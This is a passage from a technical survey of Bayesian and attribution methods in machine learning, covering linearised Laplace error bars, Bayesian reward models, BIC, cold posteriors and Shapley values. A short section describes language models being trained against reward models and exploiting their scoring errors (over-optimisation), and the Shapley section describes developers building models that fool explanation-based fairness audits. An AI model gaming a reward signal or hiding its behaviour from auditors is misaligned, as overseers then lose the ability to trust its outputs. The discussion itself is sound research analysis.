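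*Scalable Linearized Laplace Approximation via Surrogate Neural Kernel* (2026) makes the method practical for large pre-trained networks. Linearised error bars depend on the weights only through the products J(x)·J(x′), which measure how similarly the network's outputs at two inputs respond to changes in the weights. The paper trains a second network to produce short feature vectors with nearly the same products, which avoids computing J in full. Its uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those of existing approximations.

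Deliberately biasing the learned products significantly improved detection of unfamiliar inputs. If a less faithful copy of the linearised posterior is a better detector, success at detection is weak evidence that the posterior is accurate. This suggests judging detectors by testing them on the kinds of unfamiliar input that matter, as one would with any other score.

### Reward models

A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to score highly, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both procedures also favour answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, and it is most likely for answers unlike those that people compared.

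Yang and colleagues (2024) used Laplace-LoRA, a Laplace approximation over only the weights that low-rank adaptation adds to a model, to train Bayesian reward models. They found that the uncertainty estimates reduced over-optimisation when choosing the best of several answers.

Such a penalty can provide little protection even if the reward model ranks every answer's uncertainty correctly, because the size of the error bars also matters. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on 90 familiar answers and 1 on 10 unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar answer gets the highest score about 99% of the time. Subtracting two standard deviations from each score reduces this to about 19%. But if the error bars on the unfamiliar answers are 0.47 times their proper width, as happened above when the evidence formula used the stopped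 weights, the penalty reduces it only to about 83%.

The LoRA update has the same curved valleys as the two-weight model, so sampling from the Gaussian would underfit in the same way. Linearisation avoids this. But because the approximation covers only the LoRA weights, it treats the original model's weights as known exactly. The error bars therefore include the uncertainty about the update that remains after the comparisons, but not uncertainty about whether the pre-trained features suit the task.

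The comparisons may be consistently wrong. If raters prefer confident answers regardless of accuracy, the reward model will learn that preference, and its posterior will concentrate on the pseudo-true parameters, which best fit the raters' choices. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would narrow the error bars around the wrong score. A penalty based on the posterior would then shrink, making confident wrong answers easier to select.

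## Bayesian model selection: counting parameters and assuming a true model

The Laplace approximation describes uncertainty about the weights of one network. To compare whole model families, Bayesians use the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability a family gives the data when one averages over its prior:

p(data) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two families' evidence. If the families were equally plausible before the data were observed, it is also the odds between them afterward. Mattei traces the method to Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch, who began publishing on it in 1919, and notes that Alan Turing independently designed related tests to decrypt Enigma messages.

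The integral is rarely solvable, so statisticians often use a large-sample shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Deriving BIC requires plentiful data and an invertible curvature matrix. The correct-model assumption is a separate requirement, which matters when one reads the result as the probability that a model is true.

### How averaging penalises complexity

Suppose ten tosses of a coin give six heads in some particular order. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 1/1,024. In a rival model, the coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely. A bias of 0.6 fits best and gives the sequence a probability of about 1/837, which is higher than the fair coin's. But most other biases give it a lower probability than the fair coin does, and the average over all of them is 1/2,310. The evidence therefore favours the fair coin by 2.3 to 1. With nine heads,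 the average would be 1/110, and the evidence would favour the unknown bias by 9.3 to 1.

The formula penalizes complexity without an explicit term for it. Probabilities add up to one, so a family that can produce many different data sets cannot give a high probability to each. For one parameter, the formula is roughly the likelihood at the best fit multiplied by the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. This ratio of widths is called the Occam factor, after the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations.

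*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) compares a straight line through the origin with a polynomial of degree 100. Both can fit data that lie on a line, but a polynomial with random coefficients almost never looks like a line, so the polynomial model has much lower evidence. The penalty depends on which functions the prior tends to produce, so a model with many parameters need not have low evidence if its prior mostly produces functions like the true one.

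### Half of log n for each parameter

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, wanted a rule for choosing a model's dimension, such as the degree of a polynomial, because maximum likelihood always selects the highest degree available. To find one, he worked out how the evidence behaves as the number of examples n grows.

Let k be the number of parameters, θ* their best-fitting values, and A the average log-likelihood per example at θ*. Suppose first that the average log-likelihood is exactly A − λ‖θ − θ*‖², with the same curvature in every direction, and that the prior is flat. The evidence is then proportional to

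∫ exp(n(A − λ‖θ − θ*‖²)) dθ = exp(nA) · (π/(nλ))^(k/2).

This is a Gaussian integral, and each of the k directions contributes one factor of √(π/(nλ)). Taking logarithms gives

nA − (k/2) log n + (k/2) log(π/λ).

The first term is the log-likelihood at the best fit. The second is the BIC penalty, which is half of log n per parameter. This penalty arises because the posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in every direction. BIC drops the third term because it does not grow with n.

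The rest of the proof extends this to likelihoods that are not exactly quadratic. Schwarz shows that parameters far from θ* contribute a vanishing share of the integral. Near θ*, he bounds the log-likelihood between two quadratics of the form just used, with different values of λ. Both bounds give the same k/2 in front of log n, so the exact curvature doesn't matter as long as it is positive in every direction. If it is zero in some direction, no positive λ works for the upper bound. The likelihood then does not narrow the posterior in that direction, and that direction no longer contributes a factor of 1/√n.

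The curvature is always positive for the models Schwarz studied. His proof covers only linear subspaces of an exponential family, a class of distributions whose log-likelihood is strictly concave in suitable parameters. He stated this restriction, and his abstract describes the rule as a large-sample criterion.

The parameter count k must also stay fixed. BIC drops a term proportional to k, which is negligible compared with log n only if k does not grow with the data. Even when k is fixed, this term does not shrink as n grows, so BIC gives the evidence only up to a constant factor.

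Schwarz compared his rule, BIC, with Akaike's earlier criterion, whose penalty is 1 per parameter. BIC's penalty per parameter is half of log n, which is larger than 1 with eight or more examples, so BIC then favours smaller models than Akaike's criterion does.

### Integrating along the valley

The two-weight model y = abx violates the curvature condition. Take n = 10,000 examples with a mean squared input of 1, a noise variance of 1, and a least-squares slope of 1. BIC counts two parameters, so its penalty is 2 × ½ log 10,000 = 9.21.

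The likelihood narrows the posterior only in the direction across the valley ab = 1. The posterior's width in that direction shrinks like 1/√n, which gives a penalty of ½ log n, or 4.61 for n = 10,000. Along the valley the likelihood is constant and only the prior limits the weights, so that direction adds no penalty that grows with n. BIC applies the ½ log n penalty to both parameters, and so understates the evidence by a factor of e^4.61, or about 100, ignoring constant factors. With a million examples the factor would be 1,000. Singular learning theory corrects this by replacing half the parameter count with the learning coefficient.

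We can also calculate the constants, because the likelihood depends on the weights only through the slope w = ab. If a and b have independent standard Gaussian priors, the prior density of their product at w = 1 is 0.134. The likelihood is a Gaussian function of w, and its area is √(2π/n) = 0.0251 times its maximum. The true penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.134 × 0.0251, which is 5.70. With these priors, BIC understates the evidence by a factor of about 34.

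Ordinary regression through the origin, y = wx, with a standard Gaussian prior on w, contains exactly the same lines as this network. The regression's prior density at w = 1 is 0.242, so the evidence favours regression by 0.242/0.134, or 1.8 to 1, and this ratio stays the same as n grows. BIC gives odds of 100 to 1, which rise without limit as n grows.

The full Laplace formula is much more accurate than BIC here. The posterior has two peaks, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and at each one the Hessian has eigenvalues of 20,000 across the valley and 2 along it. The Laplace penalty for one peak is 6.30. Doubling the evidence to include the other peak reduces the penalty to 5.61, close to the true 5.70. BIC's error arises because BIC also assumes that both eigenvalues grow in proportion to n, but the eigenvalue along the valley comes from the prior and stays at 2.

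The gap between the BIC penalty and the true penalty widens quickly in larger networks. A linear network with one input, one output and 100 hidden units has 200 weights, so its BIC penalty is 921. With standard Gaussian priors on the weights, the true penalty is about 6.9, because the data still determine only one number, the slope.

BIC gives absurd results for a modern image classifier. The ResNet-50 from the previous section has 25 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million photographs, so its penalty is about 175 million. A parameter-free model that assigns equal probability to each of the 1,000 classes has a log-likelihood of about −8.3 million. BIC would rank this model far above the ResNet-50 even if the ResNet-50 predicted every training label with certainty.

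BIC can also penalise too little. Lotfi and colleagues report that in practice BIC tends to favour models that are too flexible, because it ignores the prior. In the regression y = wx, widening the prior on w to a standard deviation of 100 raises the true penalty from 5.1 to 9.21, while the BIC penalty stays at 4.61. As the prior widens further, the evidence for the regression keeps falling, until a model with the slope fixed at zero scores higher whatever the data. Mattei discusses this result, the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, and warns that badly chosen priors can ruin a model comparison even with unlimited data. In ordinary parameter estimation, by contrast, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

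### When every model is wrong

Schwarz's expansion takes the data as given, so it holds whether or not any of the models is correct. The correct-model assumption enters in the interpretation. Schwarz assigned each model a prior probability of being "the true one", and Bayes' theorem turns these into posterior probabilities that add up to one even if every model is false.

Suppose two models of a measurement are both Gaussian with variance 1, one with mean −1 and the other with mean +1. The measurements actually have mean 0 and variance 1, so both models are equally wrong. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is twice the sum of the measurements. With 100 measurements, that sum is as likely to be positive as negative, and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 20. In half of all experiments, the odds in favour of one model or the other exceed 700,000 to 1. Collecting more data makes the odds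 more extreme.

Mattei suggests reading a model's posterior probability as the chance that it is the most useful of the candidate models. He adds that a value close to one may only mean that the model is less useless than the others. Even this reading fails in this example, because neither model is more useful than the other.

Some guarantees still hold within a single misspecified family. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the posterior still narrows around the pseudo-true parameter, the family's closest member to the truth. The posterior also becomes Gaussian, with the right centre but in general the wrong width, as in the earlier example of Gaussian measurements with a misjudged variance. In that example, the share of 95% intervals that contain the true mean can be anywhere strictly between 0 and 100%, depending on the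 true variance.

Their theorem does not assume that the model is correct, but it still requires a unique point closest to the truth and a positive definite curvature matrix at that point. The two-weight model fails both conditions because every pair of weights with the right product is equally close to the truth.

### Bayesian regression with the wrong noise

One might conclude that misspecification affects only the error bars, and that with enough data the posterior will at least find the best available model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this with linear regression, where there are no valleys or separate minima to confuse matters. (A shorter, revised version appeared in a journal in 2017.)

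They averaged over 51 nested models, from one with no input variables to one with 50. In the control experiment, the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/40. Every model assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, so the model with four inputs was exactly right.

In the other experiment, they tossed a fair coin for each example. If it landed tails, they generated the example as before but with noise of variance 1/20. If it landed heads, they set all the inputs and the output to zero. The average noise variance was still 1/40, and the model with four inputs still contained the true regression function. The zero points look harmless because they lie exactly on that function. The models were wrong only in assuming constant noise variance.

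Bayesian averaging did very well in the control. In the experiment with the wrong noise, it favoured models with far too many inputs, made poor predictions and underestimated its own errors. It recovered only at very large sample sizes. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 inputs delayed recovery further, but made almost no difference in the control. The researchers take this as a strong indication that Bayesian averaging would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs, but they do not prove it.

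This happens because an average over many complex models can imitate noise that is small at an input of zero and large elsewhere, which no single model in the set can do. At zero, every coefficient is multiplied by zero, so models with very different coefficients make almost the same prediction. Away from zero, their predictions spread out. Averaging therefore raises the probability of the observed data, and so the evidence, but the regression function gets worse. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that Bayesian inference is working as intended if the goal is to assign high probability to the data. It fails at the related task of predicting with a small squared error.

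Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that the data count for less. They choose η by testing how well individual models drawn from the posterior predict each new example. This method, SafeBayes, was slightly worse than standard Bayes in the control and much better when the model's noise assumption was wrong. Choosing η by the evidence did not work, because it tended to give values close to 1, and η = 1 is standard Bayes. BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems in this setting.

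The researchers call their example "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data behave this way still needs to be studied. The example still refutes the general claim that a Bayesian with a slightly wrong model will find the best approximation at about the usual speed. Infra-Bayesianism, covered later, is an attempt to obtain guarantees without assuming that any hypothesis is exactly true.

### Cold posteriors

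A neural network's probability model consists of the likelihood and the prior over weights. If both describe how the data arose, averaging predictions over the posterior is optimal on average, so any adjustment to the posterior should make predictions worse. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found that one adjustment made predictions much better.

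Wenzel and colleagues sampled weights with probability proportional to exp(−U/T), where U is the negative log posterior and T is a temperature. The true posterior has T = 1. Setting T = ½ has the same effect as counting every example twice and squaring the prior. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, predictions improved markedly once T fell below 1/10, and even at T = 0.0001 they were better than at T = 1. For a text network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, the Bayesian average was worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. They called the improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

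Other researchers had been using cold posteriors for years, often with little comment. Wenzel and colleagues listed eight papers that did so and found that the cooling in two of them had begun as a mistake in the code. They knew of no published work in which a Bayesian neural network performed well at T = 1.

To check whether an inaccurate sampler had caused the effect, they generated data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, which made the model correct by construction. On this data the best temperature was 1, and their sampler's results matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower and more accurate method. This is good evidence that the effect comes from a mismatch between the model and real data, although the test networks had only ten units per layer.

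The prior was one possible cause of the effect. Each ResNet-20 with weights drawn from the usual standard Gaussian prior assigned almost all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which we would not expect of a sensible classifier. But changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to the likelihood. The people who built CIFAR-10 and ImageNet left out ambiguous images. If an image enters the data set only when S labellers independently agree, the probability of its label is the single-labeller probability raised to the power S. Ordinary training uses the first power, so it treats each label as weaker evidence than it is. Multiplying the log-likelihood by S corrects this and corresponds to a temperature of about 1/S.

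Aitchison tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 labels each. Cooling changed the error rate by a factor of about three on a subset chosen for the strongest agreement between labellers, but by only about 20% on a random subset. Adding noise to the labels also weakened the effect and eventually reversed it, as the theory predicts.

A test on CIFAR-10 images with about 50 labels each is less convincing. Cooling helped when the network was trained on one label per image but hardly helped when it was trained on all 50. If each label adds its own term to the log-likelihood, 50 agreeing labels have the same effect as one label at T = 1/50. Any theory in which the data are underweighted would predict the same result.

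Curation probably isn't the whole explanation. If one student and one checker had to agree on each CIFAR-10 image, the theory would suggest a temperature near ½, well above the values that worked best for Wenzel and colleagues. Aitchison does not expect an exact match and says other causes may contribute.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, where they ran HMC on full-sized data sets. They used 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. At T = 1 their networks outperformed both standard training and deep ensembles, and they found little sign of a cold posterior effect. They attribute most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. They left augmentation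 out because the usual way of doing it does not correspond to any valid likelihood.

Later work supports part of this account. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues from theory and experiments that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct the misspecification that augmentation introduces. But *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) built networks with a proper likelihood for augmented data and still found the cold posterior effect. Augmentation also cannot explain the result on film reviews, since Wenzel and colleagues describe the likelihood of that network as clean. Most plausibly, several kinds of misspecification contribute, and their importance varies between data sets.

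SafeBayes gives the data less weight, which corresponds to a temperature above 1, whereas cold posteriors give it more. The Gaussian example with an assumed variance of 1 shows how both can be right. With a flat prior, the temperature that gives the posterior the correct width equals the true variance, so T should be 4 if the true variance is 4 and ¼ if it is ¼. We therefore can't tell which way to adjust the temperature just from knowing that the model is wrong.

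A good posterior at T = 1 also doesn't guarantee safety when conditions change. Izmailov and colleagues found that their carefully sampled networks detected unfamiliar inputs well but were surprisingly bad at classifying data that differed from the training set.

### Evidence and generalisation

Machine learning researchers usually want to know which trained model will predict new data best, but the evidence measures how probable the training data were under the prior. Lotfi and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the log evidence into a sum. Each term is the log probability the model assigns to one training example after starting from the prior and learning from the earlier examples. The last terms show how well the model predicts after seeing most of the data. The first terms reveal little about this, but they have equal weight in the sum.

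To illustrate, they generated 100 points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only three. The nine-frequency model contained the true function and fitted it much better. Its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model, so the Bayes factor favoured the worse model by about 65 billion to 1. From 50 examples onwards, the larger model predicted new points better, but the evidence favoured the smaller one until there were 297 examples.

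The fault was in the prior, which gave every frequency the same typical size even though the high frequencies were weak in the process that generated the data. With a prior that matched this process, the nine-frequency model did well at every sample size. A family can therefore contain the true function and still have misleadingly low evidence, because the true model is guaranteed to have the highest evidence only asymptotically.

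They then trained 25 image classifiers of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and estimated the evidence of each with a Laplace approximation. Networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate when the prior precision was 100, but less accurate when it was 0.1 or 0.001. The prior precision had little effect on the accuracy itself.

The Laplace formula shows why the ranking changed. Lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 reduces the log evidence by about 5.8 for each direction in weight space that the data determine closely. Large networks tend to have more such directions, so they fall in the ranking even if their predictions stay the same.

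This experiment tests the evidence and the Laplace approximation together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed to the failure. The wave example makes a stronger case against the evidence itself, since it involved no neural network or flat valley.

Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms of the sum. In the wave example, conditioning on most of the data reversed the ranking, and the nine-frequency model scored 28.9 while the smaller one scored 11.5. Among the image classifiers, the conditional version correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low prior precision. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the match. The user has to decide how many terms to drop, and can still overfit by using the remaining terms to choose among many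 models.

### The case for using evidence anyway

The evidence has two advantages over a validation set. No data has to be held out from training, and the evidence can be differentiated with respect to the prior's settings, which makes it possible to tune thousands of them at once. Testing every combination on held-out data would be infeasible. Maximising the evidence is the standard way to choose such settings for Gaussian processes, a type of model where the integral has an exact solution.

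The marginal likelihood can also favour a constraint, which training loss never does. If data lie near a plane in a high-dimensional space, adding dimensions to a model always improves the fit, but the marginal likelihood can identify the right number of dimensions. Researchers have used it in the same way to learn symmetries, such as whether rotating an image should change its label.

In 2021, Immer and colleagues revived MacKay's approach for neural networks with a Laplace estimate that works for much larger models. They used it to tune settings during training and to predict which architectures would generalise best. According to Lotfi and colleagues, Immer's group wrote that one need only choose the model with the higher evidence.

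The results for the 25 classifiers show that this advice is unsafe if the prior is fixed arbitrarily. But Immer and colleagues also optimise the prior precision, and when Lotfi and colleagues followed that procedure, the correlation between the evidence and accuracy became positive. It was stronger when each layer had its own precision, and with a single precision for the whole network it remained negative among the convolutional networks alone. The evidence therefore seems useful for tuning the prior of one architecture, where a validation set can check the result, but it has no reliable record for ranking architectures without such a check.

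### Use in safety research

Safety researchers appear to have relied very little on BIC or Laplace evidence to compare neural networks. The main uses are in general machine learning, including the work of MacKay and Immer. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also describes how Smith and Le (2018) estimated the evidence from the width of a minimum to find the best batch size for training. Researchers who study singular models, such as Murfet and colleagues, use the standard formulas mainly to show what goes wrong when one treats a network as regular. The mistaken parameter count in BIC has therefore probably done little direct damage to safety work.

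Laplace evidence matters more indirectly, because researchers can use it to set the prior precision, which affects the error bars of a network such as a reward model. A mistake in the evidence can then make those error bars too narrow, as in the earlier example of a run that stopped too soon.

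## Shapley values: attribution borrowed from cooperative game theory

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns by working together. Influence functions, Laplace approximations and BIC depend on the curvature of a loss, but the Shapley value does not involve a loss, and Shapley's theorem does not require convexity, a large sample or a correct model. It does require a definite value for every possible subgroup. Machine learning researchers use the Shapley value to divide a prediction among a model's input features, but a neural network has no defined output when some of its inputs are missing.

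### The formula and its axioms

A cooperative game consists of n players and a function v, where v(S) is the total that the players in a subset S could earn by themselves. Suppose the players join one at a time. If the members of S are already there, player i adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders of joining:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

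where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives an example in which three men answer five, four and zero questions correctly, and a group earns $1 for each question its best member answered correctly. The third man never adds anything. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second adds $4 and the first adds $1. Averaging each man's contribution over all possible orders gives Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0.

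Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, list four properties that together single out this formula:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Dummy player:** a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if one adds two games together, each player's shares add up too.

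The proof starts with simple games in which a group earns 1 if it contains every member of a set T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are dummies and those inside are interchangeable, so each member of T must get 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines the shares. The quiz is 5 times the game where T is the first man alone, plus 4 times the game where T is the second man alone, minus 4 times the game where T is both men. The first man therefore gets 5 − 2 = 3 and the second gets 4 − 2 = 2.

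This proof does not refer to data or to a loss. In a 1971 paper, Shapley used the term "convex game" for a notion separate from convexity of a loss. It means a game in which a player's contribution never shrinks as the group gets larger. In such a game, no group could earn more by itself than its members receive in total under the Shapley value. The quiz is not convex, because the second man adds $4 to an empty group but nothing to a group that includes the first man. The Shapley value is still unique, but the extra guarantee is lost, since the first man could earn $5 alone and receives only $3.

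The number of subsets doubles with each added player, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features. To avoid evaluating every subset, Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP expresses the Shapley values as the solution to a weighted least squares problem and solves it approximately from a sample of subsets. This problem is convex for any model because its unknowns are the players' shares, not the network's weights.

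### Filling in the missing features

In Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the players are the features of one input and the total is the model's output minus its average output. Some earlier methods valued each subset of features by retraining the model on that subset alone. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, used an expected output instead, so it needed only one trained model.

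SHAP defines v(S) as the expected output when one knows only the features in S, written E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Calculating it requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every subset. Lundberg and Lee simplify this in two steps:

1. They assume that the features are independent, so they can draw the unknown ones from the training data without regard to the known ones.
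2. They assume that the model is linear, so they can set the unknown features to their averages instead of sampling them.

Neither assumption is realistic for neural networks. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and so are neighbouring words. The second step fails even for f(x) = x². If x has mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 1, but the output at the average input is 0.

Lundberg and Lee state both assumptions next to the equations and call them optional, but their experiments do not measure the error that arises when features are dependent. In a user study, people's divisions of credit matched SHAP's much more closely than those of two rival methods. One test used the quiz, and the other used a sickness score that depended on two symptoms. Both stories specified the value of every subset, so the study supports the Shapley formula but provides no evidence about how SHAP fills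 in missing features.

The assumptions were less visible to users of the software. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, tabulated what each method defines and what it computes, and the two differ for Kernel SHAP. They also cite a survey of data scientists in which many participants misunderstood SHAP's output but used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Even specialists such as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*) could not tell from the published description which feature distribution the version for decision trees assumed. They had to ask Lundberg by email.

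### Two answers for a duplicated input

Suppose a model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in real data. Both features have mean zero, and both equal 1 in the input we want to explain. The model's average output is 0 and its output on this input is 1, so the Shapley values divide one unit of credit between the two features.

Knowing x₁ alone or both features fixes the output at 1. The two definitions differ in v({2}), the value of knowing only x₂. Under SHAP's definition, x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so v({2}) is 1. Each feature then adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so the conditional Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). If we instead set x₂ to 1 and draw x₁ from its usual distribution, the average output stays at 0. Then x₁ adds 1 in either order, so the interventional values are (1, 0).

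Both pairs of numbers satisfy all four axioms, because the axioms apply to v and both definitions of v are legitimate. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that because there are so many Shapley values, the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as an argument for any one of them.

The same input looks different again if we change the model without changing any of its real predictions:

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Conditional values | Interventional values |
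|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, −1) |

Every model ax₁ + bx₂ with a + b = 1 makes the same predictions on real data. These models form the line of minima that appeared earlier for y = (a + b)x. The interventional values here are the weights a and b, which the data do not determine. Two training runs that ended at different points on the line would therefore produce different explanations of identical predictions. With weight decay, training would settle at a = b = ½, and both definitions would give (0.5, 0.5).

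Interventional values depend on outputs for inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1. Kumar and colleagues describe how a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, which makes the explanation look fair. In the table, moving from the first model to the second shifts all the credit from one feature to the other. A developer could use such a shift to hide which features a model uses from an auditor who relies on interventional values.

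Conditional values resist this trick, but they can assign credit to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. In a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to use a protected feature when it does not. Kumar and colleagues note that some researchers want this behaviour because it can expose a feature that is a proxy for another.

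Conditional values also make the attributions depend on sample size. If each feature value of an input is unique in the training data, knowing any one of them identifies the whole example. Then v(S) is the same for every non-empty S, and all the features get equal credit whatever the model does. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones avoids the problem, but the credit then depends on how similar the patients have to be.

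### Better estimates and a different target

Aas and colleagues treated the independence assumption as an error to correct. They proposed four ways to estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. One assumes all the features are jointly Gaussian, and another allows each feature its own distribution but models the dependence between them as Gaussian. A third gives more weight to training examples that resemble the input on the known features. The fourth combines this weighting with one of the Gaussian methods.

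They tested these methods on simulated data, where they could calculate the correct conditional values. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP worked well when the features were independent, but all the new methods beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The weighting method worked best when only a few features were known, since few examples match an input on many features. The simulations had three or ten features, far fewer than the pixels in a photograph.

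Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this effort improved the wrong quantity. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. In the real object x₂ may be tied to x₁, but a user can change either number alone. Finding out what the program responds to therefore means setting some inputs and letting the others vary as they normally do. The interventional value does this exactly, without assuming independence. Lundberg and Lee had presented it as an approximation, but on this view it was the right definition, and the developers of SHAP later changed its tree version accordingly.

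This makes an existing calculation correct by changing its target, as the PBRF does for influence functions. The simulations of Aas and colleagues therefore cannot settle the dispute. They show convincingly that Kernel SHAP approximates the conditional values badly, but they take those values as the truth, and Janzing and colleagues would reply that Kernel SHAP should not approximate them.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare the input with one fixed baseline, replacing each missing feature with its baseline value. They call this Baseline Shapley and prove a uniqueness theorem for it, using axioms that apply directly to the model. The user still has to choose the baseline. For an image, it might be black, grey or blurred, and each choice gives a different game.

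### Causes in the real world

A doctor or patient may also want to know how changing a feature in the world would affect a program's output. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) define v(S) as the expected output if someone intervened in the world to set the features in S to their given values, and other features changed as a result. In the duplicated case, the credit then depends on what causes what, even though the observed data are the same. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal 1, and the credit is (0.5, 0.5). If x₁ causes x₂, or a third factor causes both, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the credit is (1, 0).

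Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, where season affects temperature. Suppose it is 13 degrees on one autumn day and one winter day. Interventional values are the same for both predictions. With causal values, season also gets credit, so the explanations reflect that 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

A related proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁ in the duplicated case, x₂ gets all the credit even though the model never uses it. Heskes and colleagues point out that adding a causal link of zero strength can change these values. Consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. Each input gets ¼ when the output is 1, but declaring that the first input precedes the second changes their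 credit to 0 and ½.

All of these methods need causal knowledge that the training data cannot supply, although Heskes and colleagues give a version that works with partial knowledge. The debate continues, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. An expert may know enough to draw the causal graph for a table of medical records, but it is much less clear what the graph would be for the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt.

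Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, recommend deciding what the explanation is for before choosing the game. They apply the same model, f = x₁, in two settings. In a court, x₁ is a previous conviction and x₂ is race, and interventional values answer the defendant's question of whether the program uses race. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity. Michiels et al. argue that conditional values serve the patient better here, because losing weight might lower the heart rate.

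They also split each conditional value into a direct part and a part that comes from dependence between features. In the duplicated case, x₁ gets 0.5 directly and x₂ gets 0.5 through dependence, which shows that the model does not use x₂ itself. The direct part for x₁ is 0.5 rather than the interventional value of 1 because x₁ adds nothing in the half of the orders where x₂ comes first and already determines its value.

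Stating the question is the most useful reply in this literature, but the two examples from Michiels and colleagues show that it must be stated carefully. The patient's question is causal, and conditional values answer it only if obesity raises the heart rate. If a third condition caused both, conditional values would still credit obesity. Michiels and colleagues accept that causal values would be more intuitive, but use conditional ones because the causes are often unknown. In the court example, an interventional value of zero for race shows only that the program does not use race as an input, and the program can still discriminate through a proxy such as a postcode.

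### Equal shares and extra copies

Some problems remain even when all the features are independent and the conditional and interventional definitions agree. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together d features, each with mean zero. If one feature is unknown, the expected product is zero. Only the full set of features can have a nonzero value, so every feature receives the same attribution, f(x)/d, however large or small that feature is.

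With inputs 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. This equal split makes sense as a measure of the effect of replacing an input with its mean, since replacing either one would reduce the output to zero. It is a poor guide to the effect of small changes. Adding 0.1 to the second input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by 1%.

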